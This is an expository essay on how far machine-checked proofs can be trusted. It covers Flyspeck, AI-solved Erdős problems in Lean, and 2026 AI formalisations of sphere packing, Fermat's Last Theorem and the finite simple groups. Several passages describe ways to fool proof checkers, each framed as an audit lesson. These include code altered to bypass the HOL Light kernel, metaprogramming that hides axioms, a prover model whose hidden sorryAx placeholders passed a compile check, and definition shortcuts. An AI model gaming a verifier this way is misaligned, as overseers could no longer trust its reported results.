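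The Flyspeck team announced on 10 August 2014 that it had finished. The project had taken about 20 work-years, as Hales had predicted in 2003, and produced about 500,000 lines of code. The journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* received the paper that November, accepted it two years later and published it in 2017.

### Errors in the original proof

Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. Many of the errors listed in the 2009 revision are misprints, such as 0.2274 for 0.02274, or a constant's definition that was left out of the published version.

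One was a real gap. Part of the proof uses regions drawn on a sphere around the central ball, and the boundary of each region must be a single closed loop. If a separate group of balls sits inside a region, the boundary has two pieces. In the original argument, Hales slid the inner group sideways until it linked up with the rest, but he had not considered that it might first bump into a ball on the far side of another region. Hales and colleagues proved that this can't happen, but the proof took about thirteen pages.

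They noticed the gap while rewriting the argument for a machine, as they prepared the project's blueprint. The kernel's check played no part in the discovery. The same was true of the slips that Scholze's volunteers found.

The formalisation also exposed a bug in the original program that listed the graphs. The bug did not affect the 1998 proof, because the original calculation never reached the faulty lines. In an early draft of the revised proof, however, it caused the program to miss two graphs, each a possible counterexample that nobody would have ruled out. The referees were right to believe the theorem, but the bug showed that they also had good reason not to certify code they had not fully checked.

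Flyspeck verified a different proof from the one the referees had read. Hales calls himself a "revisionist" who preferred to improve the mathematics before formalising it. In 2007 he adopted Christian Marchal's new way of dividing up space because his revised text had grown to nearly 600 pages and he feared it would reach 1,000. He also replaced all the harder inequalities. Hales and colleagues therefore say they cannot assert that the original proof is free of error.

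In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, by contrast, the volunteers followed Scholze's own manuscript, and watching them reassured him. The Kepler referees had stopped work by the time Flyspeck was under way, and the formal proof took a partly different route from the one they had studied. The kernel's check therefore had to provide much more of the reassurance. It reassured people about the theorem, which is all that most of them need, but the 1998 manuscript remained about as uncertain as when the referees stopped.

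### How an outsider can audit the proof

An outsider who wants to check Flyspeck can begin with the formal statement, which amounts to this:

For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of points of V inside a ball of radius r is at most πr³/√18 + cr².

V is the set of centres of balls of radius 1, and it is a packing if any two different centres are at least 2 apart. A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the number of balls by r³ gives the share of the container they fill. For r = 100, the main term allows about 740,480 balls, which fill 74 per cent of the container. The term cr² covers balls that stick out through the container's wall, and its share shrinks towards zero as the container grows.

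Hales kept volume and density out of the statement because both would have required more definitions. The reader has to check little more than distance, counting, powers, square roots and π. Hales and colleagues also supply a theorem that tests these definitions. For π, it shows that the series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … converges to π/4, which identifies π uniquely. The liquid theorem is far harder to check this way because it depends on a thousand or more definitions.

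The next steps are to re-run the proof and check for extra axioms. Adams argues that an auditor should also export every logical step, replay it in a second proof assistant, and inspect the statement, definitions and axioms there. The auditor should assume bad intentions, because a contributor paid per lemma might be tempted to cheat.

Adams printed a page of Flyspeck code that he had secretly altered, to show why reading the code is a poor substitute for replaying the proof elsewhere. The altered code exploited a weakness in HOL Light that let code get around the kernel, and it proved a false formula with a fourth power where a square should have been. He challenged readers who knew HOL Light to work out how. He doubted that even the project's manager would notice such a trick in one of many 5,000-line files. Trying to replay the proof elsewhere would have exposed the trick at once, because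 the altered file would have failed to export.

Adams then partially audited the real project. He re-ran the formalisation of the main text in about three and a half hours. He exported its steps and replayed them in a stripped-down HOL Light and in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant designed to be trustworthy. Both replays produced the same final theorem, and the import into HOL Zero added no axioms. He compared the formal statement with Kepler's conjecture, checked the definition of a packing, and listed the other definitions that a full audit would have to examine.

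The audit left out all three sets of computer calculations. Adams also conceded that it was not independent, since he had worked on Flyspeck; the team's announcement lists him as one of its managers. Hales says that the Flyspeck team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee each repeated all the calculations, including the long one. Urban is a co-author of the formal proof, so only the referee may have been an outsider. That referee was able to finish checking, unlike the twelve earlier referees.

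Anyone who reads the final theorem in HOL Light will also notice that it has conditions:

```
|- import_tame_classification /\ the_nonlinear_inequalities
   ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

The formal theorem states that the Kepler conjecture follows from two claims: the list of graphs is complete, and the harder inequalities hold. HOL Light proved the inequalities in about 600 separate runs. Isabelle proved that the list is complete, but the team translated that result into HOL Light's language by hand, and HOL Light does not check the translation. Hales calls this step "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". If the translation were wrong, the Kepler conjecture would still lack a formal proof, even if both proof assistants had worked perfectly.

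The risk is probably small. Hales and colleagues point out that the translation is word for word and involves no mathematical reasoning, and that both systems took the list of graphs from the same file. But one step of the proof still depends on the statements in the two systems matching, and re-running the code in either system will not check that.

### Half a million lines that almost nobody read

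Reading all of Flyspeck would be slow and unrewarding. Its files consist mostly of commands to HOL Light, written in several personal styles. Some of the Hanoi group's commands have Vietnamese names, such as *nhanh* ("fast"), and Hales used his own abbreviations. The main text alone expands into about 1.3 billion elementary logical steps. Adams wrote in 2016 that Flyspeck and the other large formalisations had received "little, if any, independent scrutiny".

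People wrote the proofs of the 700 lemmas, and each author presumably understood his or her own part. But a search program handled the calculations. It divided the regions, chose the method for each piece and passed the results to HOL Light, which generated the formal proofs of more than 23,000 inequalities. Probably no one has read all of these proofs, which were generated years before language models could write formal proofs.

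Mathematicians nevertheless treat the result as settled. Fukui regards it as the first time a machine certified a proof that referees could not. Twelve expert readers had already supplied most of the trust in the result, and the unread formal proof added some that they could not. This gain also depended on a formal statement short enough for outsiders to check.

Unlike many AI-generated proofs, Flyspeck has a readable companion, Hales's book *Dense Sphere Packings* (2012), which sets out the mathematics. Hales gave the book's lemmas seven-letter codes that also appear in the formal proof, so a reader who wonders why a step holds can look up its code in the book. The code OUIJTWY, for example, marks an ordinary sentence about the angles of a right-angled triangle.

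## Erdős problems in 2025 and 2026: Lean proofs of a different statement

Mathematicians agree on what the Kepler conjecture says, so an auditor of Flyspeck knows what the formal statement should say. But the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of problems in his papers, and he sometimes worded them loosely or in more than one way. When AI systems began to solve these problems in Lean, people could accept a proof as correct and still disagree about which problem it solved.

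### How the problems reached AI systems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he hoped that modern techniques would settle the obscure ones and leave a core of hard ones. Where Erdős had been unclear, Bloom had to choose the most sensible version of the problem. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", and Bloom then added a forum for comments.

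In May 2025 Google DeepMind released a public collection of Lean statements, many of them from Bloom's site. Each open problem has `sorry` in place of a proof, so an AI system can try to prove the statement without a mathematician to explain the problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the collection, counts 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures. AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system, worked through the whole collection and solved nine Erdős problems.

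An Erdős problem is therefore restated twice before an AI system works on it. Bloom writes a statement of what Erdős meant, and someone else translates that statement into Lean. The kernel cannot detect a mistake in either step.

### Problem 124: a correct proof of the easier version

In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Aristotle found a proof within hours.

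The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Choose different bases d₁, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, so that 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each power of each base may appear in a sum at most once. Erdős published two versions of the question:

| | Version that Aristotle proved | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
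| Where it appeared | Two problem collections by Erdős, 1997 | Paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, 1996 |
| Powers allowed | 1, d, d², d³, … | Only dᵏ and higher, for any chosen k ≥ 1 |
| Condition on the bases | None beyond the sum above | No number greater than 1 divides all of them |
| Question | Is every large enough whole number a sum of such powers? | The same |

The 1s make the first version easy. Suppose all the powers are sorted by size, so that for 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. By Brown's criterion, a known result, every positive whole number is a sum of entries if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the total of all earlier entries by more than 1. Take any entry x. For each base d, let dᵐ be the first power not listed before x, so dᵐ is at least x. The earlier powers 1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).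 By the condition on the bases, these sums total at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

In the harder version with k = 1, the list for the same bases starts at 3. The numbers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 then cannot be formed, and a proof has to show that such gaps eventually stop. Brown's criterion no longer applies directly.

Lean users heard the news on 30 November through *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a chat thread that Nguyễn (2025) started. Buzzard replied within the hour that "before everyone goes crazy" someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm the statement. He suspected a fault in DeepMind's Lean version, and it did contain an unintended extra hypothesis. This would have weakened the theorem, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Alexeev believed he had proved a faithful formalisation of a stronger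 version of the problem on Bloom's site.

About three hours after the thread began, Bloom explained that there were two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. He rated that version at the level of a competition problem and said he had never seriously tried it. He also wondered whether Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it in 1997, though he called this pure speculation. The mathematician Terence Tao also said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis from the version Aristotle solved.

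Aristotle had therefore answered a question that Erdős did ask, and nobody in the discussion disputed the proof, but it left the 1996 question open. Comparing the Lean code with the website would not have revealed the difference, because Alexeev's version matched the question on the site. Bloom noticed the difference because he knew the older paper.

### Problem 728: a match that people worked out first

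In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used Aristotle with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on problem 728, which is about factorials. If a + b = n, then a!b! divides n!. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n while a!b! still divides n!(a + b − n)!.

This question also has a trivial solution. If a = n, both expressions equal n!b!, so the division works for every b and the excess can be arbitrarily large. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, for a fixed ε between 0 and ½. It states that, for any two chosen multiples of log n, infinitely many examples have an excess between them.

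The first Lean proof for Erdős problem #728 settled one reading of the problem. People on the website's forum had identified a different reading as the real problem, and a proof of that one followed a day later. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős problem #728*, translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics and described #728 as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system. Other forum members searched the literature for earlier solutions, and Tao noticed that the argument allows a much larger excess than the theorem claims.

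The Lean proof let people believe the theorem without refereeing the argument. But people on the forum had to decide what the theorem should state, and Tao found his improvement by looking at the argument.

It also helps if the formal statement exists before the proof, because then nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. DeepMind's collection already contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem, two famous questions in geometry, when solutions to both were announced in 2026. Formal proofs of those statements then confirmed the results.

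### How often the Lean statement is wrong

By the time of the paper, contributors to *Formal Conjectures* had corrected 291 statements that did not match their intended meaning. People who know both Lean and the mathematics review every contribution, but they still miss some mistakes. DeepMind runs its provers on the collection, and people who inspect the results mostly find faulty statements rather than solved problems.

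A later audit of 100 statements, most of them solved problems and routine tests, found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and three weakened the intended claim. The 14 per cent error rate therefore exaggerates the danger to someone reading a finished proof, since only a weakened statement gives false reassurance. But weakened statements tend to be overrepresented among finished proofs, because they are the easiest to prove.

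*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that Bloom chose for difficulty and interest. It takes 50 of its statements from the DeepMind collection. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and one of the benchmark's authors checked each of those against the original problem.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a screening of 700 Erdős problems with Google's Gemini, which wrote its answers in ordinary language. Of 200 graded answers, 63 were correct, and only 13 of those were meaningful. Requiring Lean proofs would probably have eliminated the 137 wrong answers, but it could not have separated the 13 meaningful answers from the other 50 correct ones.

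### Tao's guidance and the debate about standards

In February 2026, Tao gave general advice about a flood of claimed proofs he expected. The organisers of First Proof, a set of ten research problems for AI systems, were about to publish their solutions. He wrote that a Lean formalisation can give extremely high confidence when used correctly, but that a certificate written by AI without supervision from a Lean expert may be "unsatisfactory or even worthless". He described two ways this can happen.

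A Lean proof can add axioms beyond the standard three or rely on malicious metaprogramming, which is code that alters how Lean processes a file. In 2023 Jannis Limperg used metaprogramming to produce a proof of a false statement, and `#print axioms` did not flag the proof. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that lets the proof succeed on a technicality. Tao considered this a particular risk when AI has written the statement as well as the proof.

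Lean users had debated the same problems in December 2025, in the thread where Rute warned that each axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A single false axiom may make any statement provable in Lean, and the risk of including one grows with each axiom. A reader who is 90 per cent sure of each of five unrelated axioms should be only about 59 per cent sure that all five are true. Rute would still accept an axiom that isolates an important earlier result too hard to verify in Lean.

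He mainly proposed that trusted people write "challenge files" for well-known open problems. Comparator could then test submissions against them. Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could submit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and learn automatically whether it compiled and which axioms it used. He thought people had already scrutinized Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis thoroughly.

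Timothy Chow pointed out that this only works for famous conjectures. If an author says that Lean has confirmed some lemma in a preprint, no challenge file exists, and an average referee would find it very hard to tell whether the Lean theorem matches the written one. Chow suggested setting that case aside as too difficult for now. That case is more common in ordinary research, so the proposed standards leave much of the problem unsolved.

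### The 19 proofs that relied on a placeholder

Gusev and Bernal Neira also mention an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder. The figure comes from *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), a paper mainly about testing a new way to search for proofs.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small open model, had 128 attempts at each of the 659 problems in PutnamBench, a set of Lean statements taken from a university mathematics competition. A server compiled every attempt and checked it for `sorry`, and the search favoured approaches that passed. By this measure, the model solved 44 problems.

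Vamshi and Yang then added `#print axioms` to every successful proof and compiled it again. Nineteen depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, which left 25 real solutions. The model had used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. When this search fails, Lean in some contexts fills the gap with `sorryAx` without the usual warning. DeepSeek had already reported the trick in 2025. One participant in the Lean discussion recalled that a later version of Lean had fixed the fault, but Vamshi and Yang found that the pattern still worked in an even newer version.

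The 43 per cent rejection rate is weak evidence about AI proofs in general. When the same model wrote whole proofs without the tree search, the audit rejected 8 of 18. It rejected none from the two other models on any of the four benchmarks. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference in counts to their search method. The finding is mainly a warning against counting compiled files as proofs, and one extra command exposed all 19.

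That command does not find every problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another 2026 study in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. Such a shortcut changes what the theorem means without adding an axiom.

### Certificates that depend on stated assumptions

A proof can also openly rest on unproved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved spaces through differential equations. The model had to estimate at least a 50% chance of settling each one. After the researchers excluded 13 unsuitable problems, it solved 9 of the remaining 87, although its own estimates implied about 54.

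Mathlib lacks many of the objects in these conjectures. The Lean files therefore include the missing facts as named hypotheses, each with a comment citing the ordinary statement it represents. The difference from an axiom is visible in a simplified example:

```
-- as an axiom
axiom compactness : CompactnessLemma
theorem main : Conclusion := ...

-- as a named hypothesis
theorem main (compactness : CompactnessLemma) : Conclusion := ...
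```

Both versions prove the conclusion only if the compactness lemma is true. In the axiom version, the theorem looks unconditional, and only `#print axioms` reveals the assumption. In the other version, the assumption is in the theorem statement, where readers can see it, and `#print axioms` lists nothing unusual.

The practice makes the certificates easier to judge, and they are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract mentions assumed inputs for "a couple of questions", but the appendix lists hypotheses for eight of the nine solved problems. The certificate for the ninth includes some standard formulas as definitions. These certificates show that the new part of each argument follows from the listed facts, which is useful to an expert who already accepts those facts.

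Contributors do not always make the dependence so plain. *ProofVMM* (2026), an audit of Lean contributions to an online platform, describes a submission with 21 kernel-checked supporting theorems. The target was an unconditional result, but the construction relied on five unproved assumptions, and none of the 21 theorems helped to remove them. Some of OpenAI's 2026 papers similarly come with code that omits the main theorem.

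Khaitan and colleagues also discarded two correct answers because they had left conditions out of their own questions. One conjecture says that, for a range of values of a parameter a, every solution of a certain equation is quadratic. The equation involves a quantity raised to the power a. When a = 0, that power is always 1, so every function satisfies the equation. The model gave ½(x² + y²) + x⁴ as a counterexample, and Lean confirmed it without any added hypothesis.

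An automated check had approved this statement. One model translated the Lean back into English, and another compared the result with the source statement. The check had caught errors in earlier drafts, such as a missing rescaling that would have made a hypothesis meaningless. It passed all 13 final files, including the two that did not match the intended problem, presumably because the written questions already lacked the conditions.

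### What a reader of the statement would catch

Someone who reads the formal statement and skips the proof would catch some of these failures:

| Failure | Does the formal statement reveal it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The Lean version changes a condition | Yes | The written problem, for comparison |
| The written problem already lacks a condition | Only to someone who knows the intended problem | The original source or an expert |
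| The theorem assumes unproved facts as hypotheses | Yes | Enough expertise to judge those facts |
| A definition contains a shortcut | Not by itself | Reading or testing the definitions |
| The proof uses an extra axiom or a hidden `sorry` | No | `#print axioms` |
| Metaprogramming interferes with the check | No | Comparator and independent checkers |

Reading the proof is not the best way to catch any of these failures. Programs find the extra axioms and most of the tampering more reliably. The remaining failures concern what the theorem means. For problem 124, even a Lean expert consulting the website would have needed to know, as Bloom did, about a 1996 paper.

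## Machine formalisations of theorems already accepted: sphere packing, Fermat and the finite simple groups

Three of the largest AI formalisations of 2026 concern theorems that mathematicians had accepted for years: the densest packings of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, Fermat's Last Theorem, and the classification of finite simple groups. A machine-checked proof of such a theorem can add only as much trust as was missing. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, judge that the sphere-packing results and Fermat's Last Theorem were not seriously in doubt, and that the value of formalising them therefore "lies solely in what we get beyond mere correctness". The classification is harder to judge, because its proof is so long that even specialists know only parts of it.

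### Sphere packing and the team that was already working on it

Mathematicians also ask Kepler's question about packing balls in higher dimensions. In eight dimensions the densest arrangement, called the E8 lattice, fills about 25 per cent of space. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed in 2003 that any function meeting certain conditions gives an upper bound on the density. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found a function that gives a bound exactly equal to the density of E8, which settled the eight-dimensional problem. She and several colleagues then did the same in 24 dimensions, and she won a Fields Medal in 2022.

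The Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, written by the project's maintainers, recounts the history of the human effort to formalise this work. Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, started the project with Viazovska in 2024, partly to learn the mathematics from its inventor. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint. In late 2025 the company Math, Inc. offered the help of its AI formalisation system, Gauss. Gauss filled 30 of the project's `sorry` placeholders, including one for an integral that the team had struggled with for months. Math, Inc. submitted some of these proofs and then stopped writing.

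On 30 January 2026 Math, Inc.'s chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and told him that Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional proof. The team checked that Gauss had not changed any of their definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms. They also made a cursory search for metaprogramming tricks and ran lean4checker, a program that re-checks compiled Lean files. During these checks, Gauss finished the 24-dimensional proof. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that the company gave Gauss only the published paper for this second proof, and that Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean.

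At least in eight dimensions, the fact that nobody had read the whole proof mattered little for correctness. The team knew what the formal statement meant because they had written the definitions themselves and had worked with Viazovska for two years. The later dispute was about how Math, Inc. had behaved and whether its code was useful.

Hariharan told Scientific American, "It was our project; we put a lot of work into it". The team had planned to use part of the formalisation for a student's undergraduate thesis. Poiroux replied that in the excitement Math, Inc. had not fully considered the consequences. He understood why outsiders might think Math, Inc. had deliberately kept its progress secret, and said the company would be more careful in future.

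Math, Inc. (2026) also promised to work with the maintainers to keep the code usable. As a first step, the company had Gauss reorganise the code it had written and shorten it from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. The maintainers called the code extremely impressive for its scale and quality, but said it did not yet meet their standards. They asked volunteers to help shorten and generalise it and divide it into reusable parts. In the talk *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* that August, Hariharan (2026) called this remaining work "canonising a verification".

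Jeremy Avigad and colleagues report that cleaning up the eight-dimensional code was more trouble than it was worth, so the team threw it away and wrote a better version, still with plenty of help from AI. They accuse Math, Inc. of trying to "hijack" the project and say that it contributed nothing to mathematics beyond a demonstration of the technology. Avigad supervises Hariharan's doctorate, so he is hardly a neutral observer. But the team had publicly committed to saving the code, so its decision to discard it is good evidence that the code was poor.

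The harsh verdict also leaves out some of Gauss's work. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), whose coauthors include Viazovska and Poiroux, credits Gauss with the final stages of the verification. Gauss gave people a complete formal proof sooner than they would otherwise have had one, though hardly anyone had been waiting for it before believing the theorem.

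### Fermat's Last Theorem

Between 7 and 17 August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long. Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the theorem, could compile the code only on a machine that Anthropic lent him. He wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that, mathematically, the work "tells us essentially nothing".

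Buzzard had said publicly that he was 99.9 per cent sure of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he thinks most number theorists were 100 per cent sure. Scholze gave the same 99.9 per cent figure for his liquid theorem, but on much less evidence. Specialists had taught Wiles's proof, rewritten it and built on it for thirty years. Claude worked from one of the rewritten versions, a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. As far as Buzzard can tell, Claude followed the early literature faithfully and added nothing. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that the formalisation "hardly caused a stir".

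The certificate is about as strong as one for an unread proof can be. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a second external checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of Lean during the run, the statement of the goal, and otherwise commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

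The agents organised their work through Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. When an agent posted a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. Agents also corrected one another's plans. On the third day, one wanted to use the claim that the coefficients of certain functions have bounded denominators. Another pointed out that this was wrong, and the first abandoned the approach after finding an example in which the denominators are higher and higher powers of a prime.

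Some of the proof is human work. Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or an odd prime, so proving the theorem for those is enough. Buzzard explains that Claude's main argument covers only primes from 17 upwards. For the smaller primes, the proof can rely on an earlier formalisation by Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and Rodriguez. Claude also adapted 106 files from that project and from Buzzard's own.

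Buzzard was nevertheless excited, because if AI can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, it will soon be able to check modern research. He has long worried about the Langlands programme, a large body of work connecting number theory with other fields, where some papers assume results that are "known to the experts" but may not be written down anywhere. An autoformalisation system would have to prove those results or list them as assumptions. Readers would learn something new either way, which they did not from the formalisation of Fermat.

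### The classification of finite simple groups

A group describes symmetry. For example, there are 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same, and doing one turn after another always gives one of the 24. These turns form a group. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which do not break down further, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The largest of these, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

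About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups over several decades, in more than 500 articles. Scientific American reported in 2015 that estimates of its length ranged from 10,000 to 15,000 pages. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) notes that no one person had ever read all of it. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but a gap remained until a 1,221-page paper filled it in 2004. Most people therefore accepted the theorem because they trusted specialists, each of whom could vouch for only part of the proof.

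On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the proof, which is 43.1 million lines long. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists four core contributors, including Bhavik Mehta, who had proved Gordan's lemma for the Liquid Tensor Experiment and worked on sphere packing.

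The agents followed the published proof and found many mistakes in it, most of them minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where it had to depart from the published record. The most serious mistake concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) describes as a key theorem in the classification. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong.

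According to Huxiu, the mistake is in a proof that Walter published in 1986. The proof depends on a certain collection of groups being closed, which roughly means that the operations in the argument never lead outside it. The group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. It consists of 2 × 2 matrices whose entries come from a number system with 49 elements, and it has only 58,800 elements, far fewer than the Monster. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the specialists behind the classification, and proved a new theorem to fill the gap, based on a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976.

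Mathematicians were therefore right to trust the theorem but not its written proof. For forty years the classification had relied on an argument with a false step. This error is much bigger than the slips in Scholze's notes, and closer to the gap in the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Axiom's system had a plan based on the original papers, so a failed step showed up as a departure from the plan.

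The certificate also means that a mathematician who uses the classification no longer has to assume that all 500 papers are right, or that specialists would have noticed if one were not. But they do have to assume that Axiom proved the correct statement, which is harder to check here than for Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Does a successful proof show that the statement is right?

The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is five lines long in Tau Ceti, a Lean library separate from Mathlib, but it depends on definitions of all the families and sporadic groups. Mathlib lacks most of these definitions. On the Xena blog, Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. AI systems write and review the code in Tau Ceti, while people set the direction and report problems. In November Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions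 of the sporadic groups. He wrote that "by far the strongest evidence" for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

This argument works for some mistakes, though it may sound circular. Suppose the definition of the Monster mistakenly describes another group. The real Monster is still a finite simple group but is now missing from the list, so the statement that every finite simple group is on the list is false, and no proof of it will compile. The same is true for the other 25 sporadic groups. Very few theorems are this sensitive to mistakes in their definitions.

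The argument fails for mistakes that make the list too long. If the definition of one family is loose enough to include extra groups, the statement is still true and may be easier to prove. In the worst case, the definition would include every simple group, and the theorem would be trivial. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, gives a small example of a misleading name. A library might define `IsPrime` to mean a prime greater than 3 and then correctly prove that every such number leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6. Readers who assume `IsPrime` has its usual meaning will believe something false, since 2 and 3 are also primes.

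The length of Axiom's proof is only weak evidence that the statement is not trivial, because the agents had instructions to follow the published argument and might have done so even if a shortcut existed.

A better test is to prove the converse, that every group on the list is finite and simple. An overlong list would usually fail this test. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families, and proves their sizes and simplicity. Proving that these groups are the same as Tau Ceti's would check more than half of the sporadic definitions. *FormaTheoria* (2026), another project working towards the classification, states one of its main theorems in both directions from the start. A definition that reads "any finite simple group" would still pass the converse test, so someone has to read the definitions and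 confirm that each one constructs particular groups.

The Monster is not among Höhn's 15, but two other projects have tested it. Both concern moonshine, an unexpected connection between the Monster and a function from number theory called j. One of the coefficients of j is 196,884, which is 1 more than 196,883, the smallest number of dimensions in which the Monster can act nontrivially as a group of ordinary symmetries. The explanation involves an algebraic object called V♮, whose group of symmetries is the Monster. Guu's formal theorem states that the symmetries of V♮ form a copy of the Monster, and that the graded character of V♮, a series that records the dimensions of its successive layers, equals j minus 744. V♮ is defined in one library and the Monster in Axiom's. The two libraries described the Griess algebra in different ways and with different coordinates, so Guu had to prove that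 the descriptions match, including how elements multiply. This would probably have been impossible if Axiom's version of the Monster had been seriously wrong. The test serves the same purpose as the ℤ/n exercise in the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

Guu is more cautious about what he has proved. The theorem takes only three lines of Lean, but he points out that readers would have to inspect both libraries to learn what names such as `MonsterGroup` mean, and that both are too large to inspect quickly. The library that supplied V♮ also contains an example of how Buzzard's inference can fail. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) describes an audit by the library's developers, prompted by an outside reviewer's report. They found 97 declarations that Lean had accepted even though nothing can satisfy their hypotheses, and marked them "vacuous — do not cite". None was a main theorem, and for six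 main theorems the developers added a concrete example that meets every hypothesis.

Buzzard's inference is therefore strongest for a statement like the classification, where most mistakes would leave out a group that exists. It does not protect against impossible hypotheses or a conclusion that is too weak. Nobody needs the inference for Fermat's Last Theorem, because a person can read the statement in a minute.

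### Can anyone build on the code?

Even a correct statement with a correct proof may be of little use to other mathematicians. Avigad and colleagues want formal libraries so that they can generalise theorems, connect fields and improve definitions. They write that much of the pleasure and benefit of formalising by hand comes from noticing that a concept could be more elegant or better suited to its purpose. The Liquid Tensor Experiment produced several improvements of this kind. Avigad and colleagues expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value, and Buzzard has no plans to stop his own project. He has promised his funders additions to Mathlib and a document that lets people explore a more modern proof, and Anthropic's code provides neither.

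In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis ranks the definitions in a preprint he never submitted above the classical problem he solved with one of them. In the past, he argues, people usually needed new concepts to prove hard theorems and had to understand their own proofs, so a major theorem was a sign that its author had found ideas others could use. He thinks this also explains why the many mistakes in published papers tend to be fixable. The Unbalanced Group Theorem fits that account, since a theory from 1976 was enough to repair it.

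His worry applies more to new theorems than to these three, because people had already supplied the concepts. But another danger he describes does apply to them. He once announced a theorem on a conference slide without writing up the proof, and he now thinks this removed any incentive for someone else to write it up. A hasty formalisation could have the same effect, because few students will spend two years on a careful version of something a company has already finished. Avigad and colleagues have this in mind when they call a lousy formalisation worse than none.

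Some of the differences between machine-written code and Mathlib can be measured. The figures below combine Anthropic's and Axiom's counts with the size of Mathlib:

| | Lines of Lean | Theorems and other declarations | Lines for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Under 2.6 million | About 400,000 | 6 or 7 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | About 560,000 | About 23 |
| Classification | 43.1 million | 2.05 million | About 21 |

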